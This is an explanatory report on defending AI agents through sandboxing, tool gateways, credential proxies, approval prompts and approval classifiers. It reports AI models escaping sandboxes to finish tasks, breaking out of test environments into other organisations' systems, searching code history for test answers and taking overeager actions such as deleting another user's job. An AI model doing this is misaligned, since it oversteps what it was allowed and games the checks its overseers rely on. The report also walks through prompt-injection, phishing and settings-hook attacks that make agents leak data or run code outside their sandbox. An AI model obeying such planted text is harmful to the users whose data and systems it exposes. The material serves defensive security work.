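# Access limits for AI agents: defences at the endpoint, before the model and at the backend

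## How AI agents reach tools and data, and how they are turned to harm

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, an ordinary program carries it out, and the model reads the result. This repeats until the model marks the task as done. The agent acts through tools, which are functions for jobs like reading a file, querying a database, sending a message or making a payment. Much of what an agent reads comes from untrusted people, but its tools run with its owner's authority. An instruction planted in an email or a web page can therefore make the agent act against the person or company it works for.

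Access limits are rules on what an agent can reach and do. These limits, and filters on what the agent reads, operate at three layers. The endpoint layer is the machine where the agent runs, including its isolation, file and network boundaries, and requests for approval. The pre-model layer inspects or changes text before it enters the model's context. The backend layer consists of the gateways and services outside the agent that control which calls succeed and whose authority they use.

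### The agent loop

A mail-order shop might run its support agent on an employee's laptop. The agent reads and answers customer email, looks up orders in a database, issues refunds through a payment service and fetches web pages, such as a courier's tracking page. A customer writes to ask where her parcel is.

The program around the model first assembles the context, all the text the model has to work from. Here it contains the shop's standing instructions, the goal (answer this customer), a description of each tool, and the email. The model uses this context to generate a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments. In this case the function is the order lookup and the argument is an order number. The program runs the lookup, adds the result to the context and sends the updated context back to the model, which may then call another tool or write the reply.

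The model only produces text. Ordinary code must act on that text before anything happens to a database or bank account, so code can check, alter or refuse every tool call first. Code can also inspect what a tool returns, but this is much harder because it requires interpreting free text.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, divides tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something. The order lookup is retrieval and the refund is execution. The two categories can overlap. Fetching a web page collects information, but it also sends a request to somebody else's server, and that request can carry data with it.

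One request often sets off several tool calls. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to help prepare for a meeting. The agent may check the calendar, search Slack messages and email, and open documents in Google Drive. These calls bring text written by dozens of other people into the agent's context.

### The Model Context Protocol

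Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Before that, developers generally had to write a separate connector for each combination of AI application and service.

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the agent's application contains a client that reaches each service through a server, a program that offers tools and data. Under the specification, the client requests the server's list of tools, and the server returns a definition of each, with its name, a schema for its arguments and usually a plain-language description. The application puts these definitions into the context, and the model chooses a tool. The client then sends the tool's name and arguments to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result. The list can vary with the caller's permissions, so a server can leave out the refund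 tool for an agent that should not issue refunds.

In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed sessions and tightened its authorisation rules. Each request now carries everything a server needs to process it, and its web headers include the tool's name. A tool gateway is a program between the agent and its tools that authenticates, authorises and logs calls. It can refuse a refund call by reading the header alone, but the refund's amount is only in the request's body unless the server's developer marks that argument to be copied into a header. Because a single request holds no history, a gateway that judges a call by what the agent read earlier has to keep its own record.

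A server's operator writes its tool descriptions, and the model reads them, so a malicious operator can hide instructions there. The specification also lets servers attach annotations about how a tool behaves, but requires clients to distrust these unless they trust the server. According to Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026), servers can now also supply skills, which are written instructions for multi-step work, and these update with the server so that users have nothing separate to install. The instructions can therefore change without a new installation for anyone to review.

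A local server runs on the user's machine and a remote one runs elsewhere. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an account of the company's own defences and failures, stresses this difference because an administrator can read a local tool's code and pin its version, whereas a remote tool can change its behaviour at any point after approval. Local servers pose a different problem because they run next to the user's files. In the shop, suppose the connector to the order database is local while mail and payments are remote services.

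MCP is now widely used. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, count more than 700 million downloads of its developer kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million a month a year earlier. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use it, since automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly. Tool calls are a better measure, and the Agentic AI Foundation, which has stewarded the protocol since December 2025, reports that calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the directory for Claude lists over 950 servers, with millions of daily users. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare all support the July 2026 version of the protocol.

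### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the indirect form, the text arrives in content the agent reads, such as a web page, a document or a tool's output, and the attacker never interacts with the agent directly. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a request for approval in a CV, and the model may treat it as an instruction.

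The title draws a comparison with SQL injection, an older attack in which a stranger types database code into a web form and the database executes it. Developers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the stranger's input separately so that the database can never interpret the input as a command.

A language model has no equivalent separation between instructions and data. It receives one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and predicts the next one. An application can label parts of the sequence as instructions or data, and developers can train the model to give the labels weight, but the labels are only more tokens. David C concludes that detection, training and marking all try to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it, and that prompt injection may never have a fix like the one for SQL injection. This argument is based on how models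 work, so it explains why no guarantee is available but not how often a well-trained model fails.

Support agents face a further difficulty that better labels would not remove, because the shop wants the agent to act on what customers write. "Please send the replacement to my office" is an instruction inside untrusted data, and following it may be the right thing to do. The agent has to work out which requests the sender is entitled to make, and an email's wording is weak evidence of that.

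In direct prompt injection, the attacker's text comes through the user, who may be the attacker or an innocent person tricked into passing it on. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, in a controlled exercise, phished a colleague into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt read like routine setup work, but one step sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. The company's model-level defences judge actions against the user's intent, and here the user appeared to have requested every step. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the theft. The exercise used a single prompt, so the result is not a general failure rate, but it does show that a model has little basis for detecting an attack delivered by a trusted person.

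### The confused deputy

Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it on their behalf. The shop's agent can become one because it can read the order database and send mail from the shop's account, while the stranger who writes to it can do neither.

In conventional software, a developer can fix a confused deputy, for example by making the program check whose request it is serving. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to plan for the confusion. The impact to plan for, called the agent's blast radius, is then the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, regardless of how well the model behaves.

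David C also cites a rule from a public exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. No customer of the shop may see the customer list, so an agent with a customer's email in its context should not have access to the list either. But customers cannot pay themselves refunds, so an agent held strictly to the rule could not issue any. To let it do so, the shop has to grant a small exception, such as allowing refunds only to the original card and only up to the price of the order.

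Calls that are harmless on their own can cause harm in combination, so checking them one by one is not enough. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, treats this as a defining property of attacks on agents. The shop agent's job includes looking up customer records and sending email, but emailing the records it has looked up is a breach.

### Three sources of harm

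Besides outside attackers, Anthropic lists users and the model itself as sources of harm that the same limits have to cover. An employee might run a destructive command without understanding it, ask the agent to get round a check that annoys them, or set out to steal. The model can also take a harmful step that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach) to finish a task, and search a code repository's history for the answers to a coding test. The company's explanation is that more capable models make fewer plain mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. In the shop, a model trying to settle a complaint might split one large refund into two that each fall under the limit.

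Kim and colleagues instead classify attackers by their access: external attackers can only plant content, user-level attackers can write to the agent, and internal attackers can tamper with its model or memory. This scheme is good for studying attacks, but Anthropic's list is more useful for setting limits because it includes the case with no attacker.

A limit on access works the same way against planted instructions, a dishonest employee or a model that improvises. For example, if a password never enters the sandbox, code inside the sandbox cannot leak it. A filter that looks for planted instructions does little to stop the employee and nothing to stop the model.

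### One malicious email, step by step

Suppose the shop receives an email that looks like a delivery complaint but also contains an instruction to send the full customer list to an outside address. Unless something stops it, the agent reads the email, treats the instruction as part of its task, collects the records and sends them.

| What happens | Layer | What could stop it there |
|---|---|---|
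| The mail tool fetches the message | Pre-model | A filter strips hidden text, or holds back a message that looks like an attack |
| The message enters the context and the model adopts the instruction | Pre-model | Marking the message as data makes this less likely, without excluding it |
| The model asks the database for all customers | Backend | The agent's database account can return only the order under discussion |
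| The model looks instead for an exported customer list on the laptop | Endpoint | The sandbox hides every folder the agent does not need |
| The model calls the mail tool with the outside address | Endpoint | The employee sees the recipient and refuses |
| The mail service receives the call | Backend | The service accepts replies to the customer who wrote, and no other recipient |
| The model tries a web request that carries the data | Endpoint | Egress control, a rule on where data may go, blocks unknown destinations |

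The position of each control affects what it can stop. Because mail is a remote service, the stolen list would leave from the mail provider's machines. A network rule on the laptop would let the call through, because it would look like a normal connection to an approved service. The recipient rule at the mail service would block the message, but it fails if the attacker writes in as a customer and asks for the list in the reply, because the attacker is then a permitted recipient. The database limit prevents this too, since an agent that can fetch only one order has no list to send.

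### How to measure a defence

The database limit in the table is a deterministic control, a fixed rule in ordinary code that gives the same answer whatever the model was told. If the filter on incoming mail relies on a trained model's judgement, it is a probabilistic control, and some attacks will get past it. A developer can still write the wrong rule for a deterministic control or implement it badly, and it will then fail in the same way every time. The advantage of a deterministic control is that people can find such an error, fix it and check the fix.

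The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's task. This rate can fall even if the model is just as easy to fool. If the agent requests the customer list and the database denies access, the attack has failed. The rate also depends heavily on how hard the testers try. A static attack uses the same text every time, while in an adaptive attack the attacker revises the attack to get past the particular defence. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate against its model Claude Opus 4.7 (since superseded) was about 0.1% for single attempts and around 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

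Both numbers describe the same model. If every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The measured figure is somewhat lower, but still fifty or sixty times the single-attempt rate. The second number is the relevant one for the shop, because anyone with an email account can write to it a hundred times.

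An agent that does nothing will have a low attack success rate, so testers also need to measure task success, or utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes with the defence switched on. If the shop receives 500 emails a day and its filter wrongly holds back 2% of them, ten customers a day get no answer, and the staff will soon want to turn the filter off.

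## Isolating the agent on the machine where it runs

The shop's agent acts on the employee's laptop only through ordinary programs. Unless somebody restricts them, these programs run with the employee's permissions, so the agent can open her tax return as easily as the folder of reply templates. Isolation prevents the programs from reaching most of the laptop, whatever the model has read.

A program has to send a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system, before it can open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Operating-system sandboxes and containers rely on the laptop's own kernel to refuse forbidden requests. gVisor places a substitute kernel between the program and the laptop's kernel, and a virtual machine has its own kernel. The difference matters when the laptop's kernel has a bug, because a program that exploits the bug may get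 past every rule that kernel enforces.

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, give approximate start-up times for the main types.

| Mechanism | What enforces the boundary | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox (bubblewrap) | The laptop's kernel, which applies rules to a process and everything it starts | 30 ms |
| Container (Docker without administrator rights) | The laptop's kernel, which gives the container its own view of files, processes and network | 300 ms |
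| Container with a user-space kernel (gVisor) | A substitute kernel that intercepts system calls | 200 ms |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | Virtual hardware with a separate kernel | 100 ms |

The strongest type of isolation is not the slowest. These figures come from the developers of a competing tool, and they matter most when an agent starts a fresh environment for every command, because an environment that stays up for a whole session starts only once.

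The ranking by strength is also rough. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) accepts that containers isolate less well than small virtual machines, but finds Seatbelt, the macOS sandbox, hard to rank because its strength depends on the attack. A strictly configured operating-system sandbox can easily leave an agent with less access than a carelessly configured container.

### Operating-system sandboxes

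macOS includes Seatbelt, and Linux users can install bubblewrap, a small tool that uses the kernel's own isolation features. Both attach restrictions to a process when it starts, and every program that process launches inherits them. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex use Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux.

According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a sandboxed command can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, and can reach the network only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each destination. By default, however, it can read almost the entire computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, and Anthropic supplies no ready-made list of credential files to block. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes similar defaults for Codex, which can read nearly everywhere, write only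 in its workspace and use the internet only if the user allows it.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's file tools follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. The shop's connector to the order database is a local MCP server, so the sandbox would not restrict it. To sandbox the connector as well, the shop would have to wrap the whole agent process. Anthropic publishes a sandbox runtime that does this with the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap mechanism as the built-in sandbox. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends the runtime, a container or a virtual machine for unattended agents.

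By design, Claude can also ask to rerun a command outside the built-in sandbox if the command fails inside it. Depending on the mode, a person or a second model decides whether to allow the retry, or the command runs without approval. A permission rule the user already wrote for the same command also approves the retry. An administrator can switch the retry off.

Many of the exceptions exist because some tools do not work inside the sandbox. Docker is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox, and most database drivers cannot connect even to an approved host because they ignore the proxy. Users can exclude such a tool, but an excluded command runs with the user's full access. If the exclusion covers a script in the project folder, the agent can rewrite the script and then run it outside the sandbox. In return for these inconveniences, users get fewer interruptions. Anthropic measured an 84%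 drop in permission prompts after it introduced the sandbox.

Windows had no built-in tool suited to isolating the agent, and OpenAI's attempts to build a substitute show that a restriction can look effective without being enforced. Wiesen's team rejected AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox, because it is designed for applications whose needs are known in advance. They rejected Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual desktop, because it would separate the agent from the user's real files and tools and isn't available in the Home edition of Windows. A third option, lowering the trust label on the project folder, would have opened the folder to every low-trust process on the machine.

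The team's first working version limited file writes well, but it blocked network access mainly by giving tools a dead proxy address, which any program could bypass by connecting directly. The current version runs commands under a separate Windows account, and a firewall rule blocks that account's outgoing traffic. Installation is therefore more complicated and needs administrator rights.

### Containers

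A container has its own file system, list of processes and network settings. A file on the laptop is not visible inside the container unless someone mounts it, which makes it available at some path there. In an operating-system sandbox, by contrast, most files are usually readable until someone blocks them. The agent can start any program installed in the container and change whatever the mounts and settings leave writable.

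The container still shares the host's kernel, so a kernel bug that affects one container affects all of them, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out. Containers also slow software down somewhat. In Wang and Zheng's test on a single workstation, the database Redis handled about 76% as many requests in Docker as it did without isolation. Somebody also has to build and update the container's image, which is the package of software it starts from.

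How well a container isolates an agent depends heavily on its settings. The container in *Steerability via constraints* (2026) has a read-only file system, no administrator privileges, no way to gain new privileges, a limit of 200 processes, and fixed limits on memory and processor use. Its designers still treat it as a weaker boundary than a virtual machine, and use it only when the agent and the user both need the graphics processor.

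*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker settings in two proprietary agent products tested in 2025. In one product, the container could reach internal cloud storage that held copies of customers' code. In the other, the container had unrestricted outgoing network access and held leftover certificates and internal addresses. Its files also persisted between sessions, so one user's data might have reached another. The developers had assumed that their cloud infrastructure was secure enough because it already hosted other applications. Two products are too few to show how common such faults are. Developers may never notice a missing restriction, because the container runs normally without it.

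### Containers with a user-space kernel

gVisor adds a second barrier to a container. It is a program that plays the role of a kernel: it intercepts the container's system calls and controls which of them lead to requests to the real kernel. An attacker inside therefore has to get through gVisor before reaching the host's kernel. The agent's access to files is the same as in an ordinary container and depends on the mounts.

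*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and slows sequential file reads by 20 to 40%. Users hardly notice, because the model takes between half a second and three seconds to respond. The same would be true for a support agent like the shop's. Slower file access would matter more for an agent that compiles large programs, and Wang and Zheng add that some build tools have trouble with gVisor's substitute kernel.

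Anthropic uses gVisor to isolate the code that Claude runs in its chat service, claude.ai. According to Anthropic's May 2026 account of its products, this code runs on the company's servers, in a file system that lasts for one session. The code cannot access the user's computer, which protects the user's files but rules out much of the work people want agents to do. The main danger is that one customer's code might reach another customer's data or Anthropic's own systems.

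### Virtual machines

A virtual machine runs a complete operating system on hardware simulated by a hypervisor, a program on the host laptop. Even with full administrator rights, an agent inside can read, write and start things only within the virtual machine and through any folders, network connections or other channels that the host has opened to it. To reach the rest of the laptop, it would have to break the hypervisor.

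MicroVMs are small virtual machines that leave out most of the simulated hardware, so they start quickly and offer less to attack. *Tracekit Box* uses Firecracker, a hypervisor for microVMs, to run each job in its own virtual machine.

Anthropic chose a full virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work. Many of Cowork's users cannot judge whether a shell command is safe, so asking them to approve one gives little protection. The only parts of the host visible inside the virtual machine are the folder the user selects and Claude's settings folder.

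In Cowork's original design, the agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine, so no outside program could grant an exception. In Claude Code, an outside process decides for each command whether to apply the sandbox, and a persuasive injected prompt or a careless click can influence that decision. But any failure while the virtual machine was starting made Cowork unusable. Anthropic moved the loop outside so that Claude could still respond and help find the fault, and kept code execution inside. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still limits the code's access to files and the network.

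Local MCP servers also moved out of the virtual machine. Inside it, they were hard to audit and tended to break after updates, and some had to communicate with programs on the host. They now run like any other software the user installs, and administrators decide which to allow. The shop's database connector would therefore also run outside the virtual machine, so isolating the agent's code there would not limit what the connector can do.

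People often use none of these protections. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that 26 (38%) ran their agent in a sandbox. Of the 35 who had never used one, most had not considered it. Current and former sandbox users complained most often about networking, setting up their tools again, and moving files in and out. Prasakis recruited mostly through professional contacts and a university, and a third of the respondents worked in security, so the share of ordinary users who sandbox their agents may well be lower.

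### What the agent may do with the files it has

An agent can still damage the files inside its boundary. In Claude Cowork, users can mount a folder in one of three modes. Read-only mode lets the agent read files but not change them, read-write mode also lets it create, change and delete them, and no-delete mode allows everything except deletion. The shop could mount its reply templates read-only, give the agent a read-write folder for drafts, and use no-delete mode for customers' photographs of damaged goods. The agent can still overwrite a file in no-delete mode, so the shop would still need a backup of the photographs.

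Sandlock also offers copy-on-write, which stores the agent's changes separately from the original files so that the user can inspect them before accepting or discarding them all. This protects files from deletion and overwriting, but it cannot recall an email or undo a refund.

A file boundary must also account for symbolic links, which are entries in a folder that point to a file or folder elsewhere. Suppose the agent may read only the templates folder, and that folder contains a link to the employee's private documents. A program that checks the requested path before following the link will approve it, because the path is inside the templates folder. The operating system then follows the link and opens the private documents. Anthropic's rule is to resolve the link first and then check where it leads.

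Even this can fail if the link changes after the check but before the file opens. Sandlock avoids the problem by leaving path rules to the kernel, which applies them as it opens the file. This is one reason to prefer the operating system's controls to a check in the agent's application.

### Keeping credentials outside

An agent often needs a password or key to use a service, but the secret does not have to be in the sandbox. In Claude Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, the operating system's protected store for passwords. The virtual machine receives a token with narrower rights. The token is valid for one session, and the company can revoke it without affecting the user's own login.

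For other services, a proxy can supply the secret at the last moment. The process has three steps:

1. The sandbox contains a placeholder that looks like a key but has no value.
2. A program in the sandbox sends a request with the placeholder in it.
3. A proxy outside checks the destination and, if it is an approved one, replaces the placeholder with the real key.

SideKernel, Prasakis's virtual machine for coding agents, has a proxy that adds the agent's own login in this way. *Tracekit Box* is stricter than most. It inserts the key only for exactly specified hosts and in one part of the request, and removes the key from any response that repeats it. Claude Code's sandbox can also replace a placeholder with the real key, as an option. The proxy must be able to decrypt traffic to do this, which takes extra configuration. If the user forgets that step, the placeholder reaches the service and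 the login fails without exposing the key. On macOS, Claude Code cannot use placeholders for credential files, so it blocks the files instead.

Keeping a key outside the agent's environment prevents theft but not misuse. An injected instruction could not copy the shop's payment key, but it could still make the agent request a refund, and the proxy would add the real key to that request. Preventing such misuse requires limits on what the key permits.

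### Why file and network boundaries would have stopped the phishing exercise

The theft in Anthropic's February 2026 phishing exercise required both access to the file with the employee's cloud credentials and a connection to the outside server, so removing either one would have stopped it. Better judgement by the model might not have stopped the theft, since Anthropic notes that a human contractor with the same instructions would have complied.

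A sandbox with default settings would have offered limited protection. Under the defaults Anthropic now documents, a sandboxed command could still read the credentials. Connecting to an unfamiliar server would normally trigger an approval request, but it would go to the employee who had just fallen for the phishing message.

A reliable defence has to block unapproved connections without asking the user. Claude Code has a setting that blocks connections to any destination outside an approved list, and administrators can impose such a list on the whole company. Blocking access to credentials takes more care because the sandbox's rule against reading a file applies only to shell commands. The agent's file-reading tool needs a matching rule, or the whole process needs to run in an environment that does not contain the file.

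After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt in Slack to discuss it, and somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive marker to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### Settings that ran before the user agreed

A boundary is also of little use if code runs before it is in place. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which involved code that ran before the user had consented to anything.

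In the simplest case, a developer downloads someone else's project to review it. The project can include a Claude Code settings file that defines a hook, a command that runs automatically at a certain moment. Claude Code read these settings at startup, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder. A hostile author could therefore run a command on the developer's machine as soon as the developer opened the project, without prompt injection or a mistake by the model.

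Anthropic fixed all three flaws by preventing Claude Code from interpreting or running anything from a project's settings until the user has accepted the folder. The company advises other developers to treat opening a project and loading its configuration as suspiciously as a request from the internet.

A compromised agent could also use these same files to escape the sandbox, by writing a hook that the next session runs outside it. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks changes to its settings files, hook folders and the shell's start-up files, even in folders where the agent may otherwise write. On Linux, Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime lists the files to protect only at launch, so it misses those in projects that the agent creates or downloads later. Anthropic tells users to review these projects after an unattended run.

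### Endpoint detection and its blind spot

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records what programs do on each computer and raises an alert when something looks suspicious. Commands in an operating-system sandbox still run as ordinary processes on the host, so EDR can record them. A virtual machine appears to EDR as a single process whose contents it cannot inspect. Security teams evaluating Claude Cowork asked Anthropic about this, and the company currently lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, which helps with investigations but does not provide live monitoring.

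Visibility alone would not be enough. In the products that Eykholt and colleagues tested, existing monitoring failed to flag the malicious activity because that activity came from trusted internal services. An agent following an attacker's instructions looked like the company's own software at work. Detection tools need to be able to identify which actions belong to an agent, and ideally to which task.

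Microsoft has started to build isolation for agents into Windows. Microsoft (2025) introduced separate Windows accounts for agents, so that administrators can set an agent's permissions separately from the user's. It also introduced an agent workspace, off by default, which Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* describes as a separate Windows session that uses fewer resources than a full virtual machine. In June, Microsoft released an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers, in which developers declare what an agent may reach and Windows enforces those limits (Microsoft, 2026). Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents* reports that administrators can choose between levels of containment, including process isolation and session isolation.

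InfoQ (2026) describes a Microsoft service for agents on Azure that runs each sandbox in a microVM and blocks outgoing traffic by default. The report also describes Guardian Shell, a Linux project that enforces rules for each agent through hooks in the host's kernel. Hooks there can cover individual processes, but the agent has to share that kernel.

Docker Sandboxes, a free product that runs agents in microVMs, partly addresses the blind spot by listing every domain an agent contacts. Prasakis compared it with other local microVM tools, including his own, and found this feature in none of them. A security team can use the list to see where traffic went, but not what the agent did inside the microVM to produce it.

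### Checking that the boundary exists

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) then reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic found those incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs and traced them to an internet connection that neither it nor its testing partner had known was open.

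In Anthropic's cases, the boundary everybody relied on was missing. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had depended largely on the configuration of the environment, with too little additional protection. It now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, keep the keys for the model's service outside the environment, and have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins.

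An ordinary installation can fail just as quietly. Claude Code's sandbox is off until someone turns it on. If it then cannot start, for example because a component is missing, commands run without it unless an administrator has set the program to stop. OpenAI says Codex applies its sandbox automatically in its default permissions mode, so users don't have to turn it on.

The shop can test its own boundary in a few minutes. From inside the agent's environment, someone should try to open a private document, change a read-only template and connect to an unapproved website. All three attempts should fail. They should also confirm that permitted actions still work, since a sandbox that blocks everything would pass the first test. Wang and Zheng checked Sandlock with ten such cases, including both permitted and forbidden actions, and it handled all ten correctly. Test results apply only to the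 configuration tested, so the shop needs to repeat the checks after an update or a new connector.

Custom software deserves the most attention in these tests. Across Anthropic's products, the established hypervisors and system-call filters held up, while a network proxy the company wrote itself let data out through an approved domain.

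## Asking a person or a second model before each action

Even when isolated, the shop's agent can misuse the tools it needs for its job. The payment service is remote, so the sandbox can't distinguish a fraudulent refund from a fair one. To tell them apart, a person or a second model has to check the proposed action before it runs.

### What a person needs to know

In Manual mode, Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, lets its agents edit the user's project files freely, but they must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home folder because such a write could change the agents' permissions.

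The user typically sees the command or the name of the file, and allows or refuses it. To decide well, the user needs to know what the action will do, whether the task needs it and whether anyone can undo it, but the text of a command may reveal none of this. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who asks an agent to delete old build files and recompile. The agent proposes the standard command. In one project the command deletes only the build files, but in another, where the approval prompt is identical, a configuration file makes it delete the source code as well.

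*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. The shop's employee would have a similar problem with a prompt that gave only an order number and an amount, because she would also need to know what the customer paid and what went wrong.

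### Approval fatigue

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most proposed commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. Partway through each tester's coding session, the experiment replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, so people with something to lose might refuse more often. But the stakes were equally low throughout the session, so they do not explain the decline.

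Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They watch the whole run instead of checking each step. This may suit a programmer who can restore an earlier version of a file, but an employee who notices a bad refund after the agent has sent it is too late to stop it. Anthropic's sandbox removed most permission prompts, yet a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

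Independent studies also find that attention fades. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and people may well underreport this. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied a related task, the review of finished code that AI agents submit to open-source projects. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate for this code rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and they put less effort into comments. Their approval rate for human-written code fell over the same period.

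The shop's employee is probably more like the participants in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, than like a programmer. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these seven. One of the seven was a phone call to confirm a flight, which most people probably saw as helpful. Without that call, the approval rate was about a third.

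Yan let another group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and the group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the prompts appeared, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task. Overall, this group blocked fewer of those actions than the people who decided on every action. Yan could not establish why, but "ask" clearly protects less than it appears to, because it only postpones the decision.

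### A second model as the approver

Claude Code's auto mode gives most of these decisions to a classifier, a second model that judges whether the user's request covers each proposed action. Auto mode became the default on individual and team plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that newer versions start in it on every plan.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions the classifier checks. Read-only tools, and actions that match a narrow rule the user has already written, run without a check. Edits to files in the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them later. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, which would include the shop's refunds.

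The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes the results because they may contain planted instructions. But if the agent proposes a refund for an order the employee never mentioned, the classifier cannot determine without the results whether the order number came from the database or the agent made it up.

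Anthropic designed auto mode mainly to prevent overeager actions, in which the agent understands the goal but does more than the user would approve. In one case, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computing cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else.

The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length, but only about actions the first has flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the two stages together caught about 83% of overeager actions, missed 17% and blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them overeager:

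| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions allowed, out of 10 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 990 | 84 | 4 |

The second stage removes 80 false alarms but lets through about one more overeager action. With both stages, the classifier blocks about 12 actions, of which 8 are overeager and 4 harmless. If only one action in 1,000 were overeager, there would still be about 4 false alarms, so most blocks would be mistakes. A mistaken block does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user. The two overeager actions that the classifier misses are more serious because they have already run.

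The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, nine of which the classifier missed. The true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample also excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic took it from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of important systems, but it compares well with hurried review. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

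### Where automatic approval fails

Vague requests are much harder for the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks that deliberately left the target or the risk unclear. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, partly because over a third of all the agent's changes were edits to project files, which the classifier never checks. Among the actions it did check, the classifier still missed 70% of those that exceeded the user's authority.

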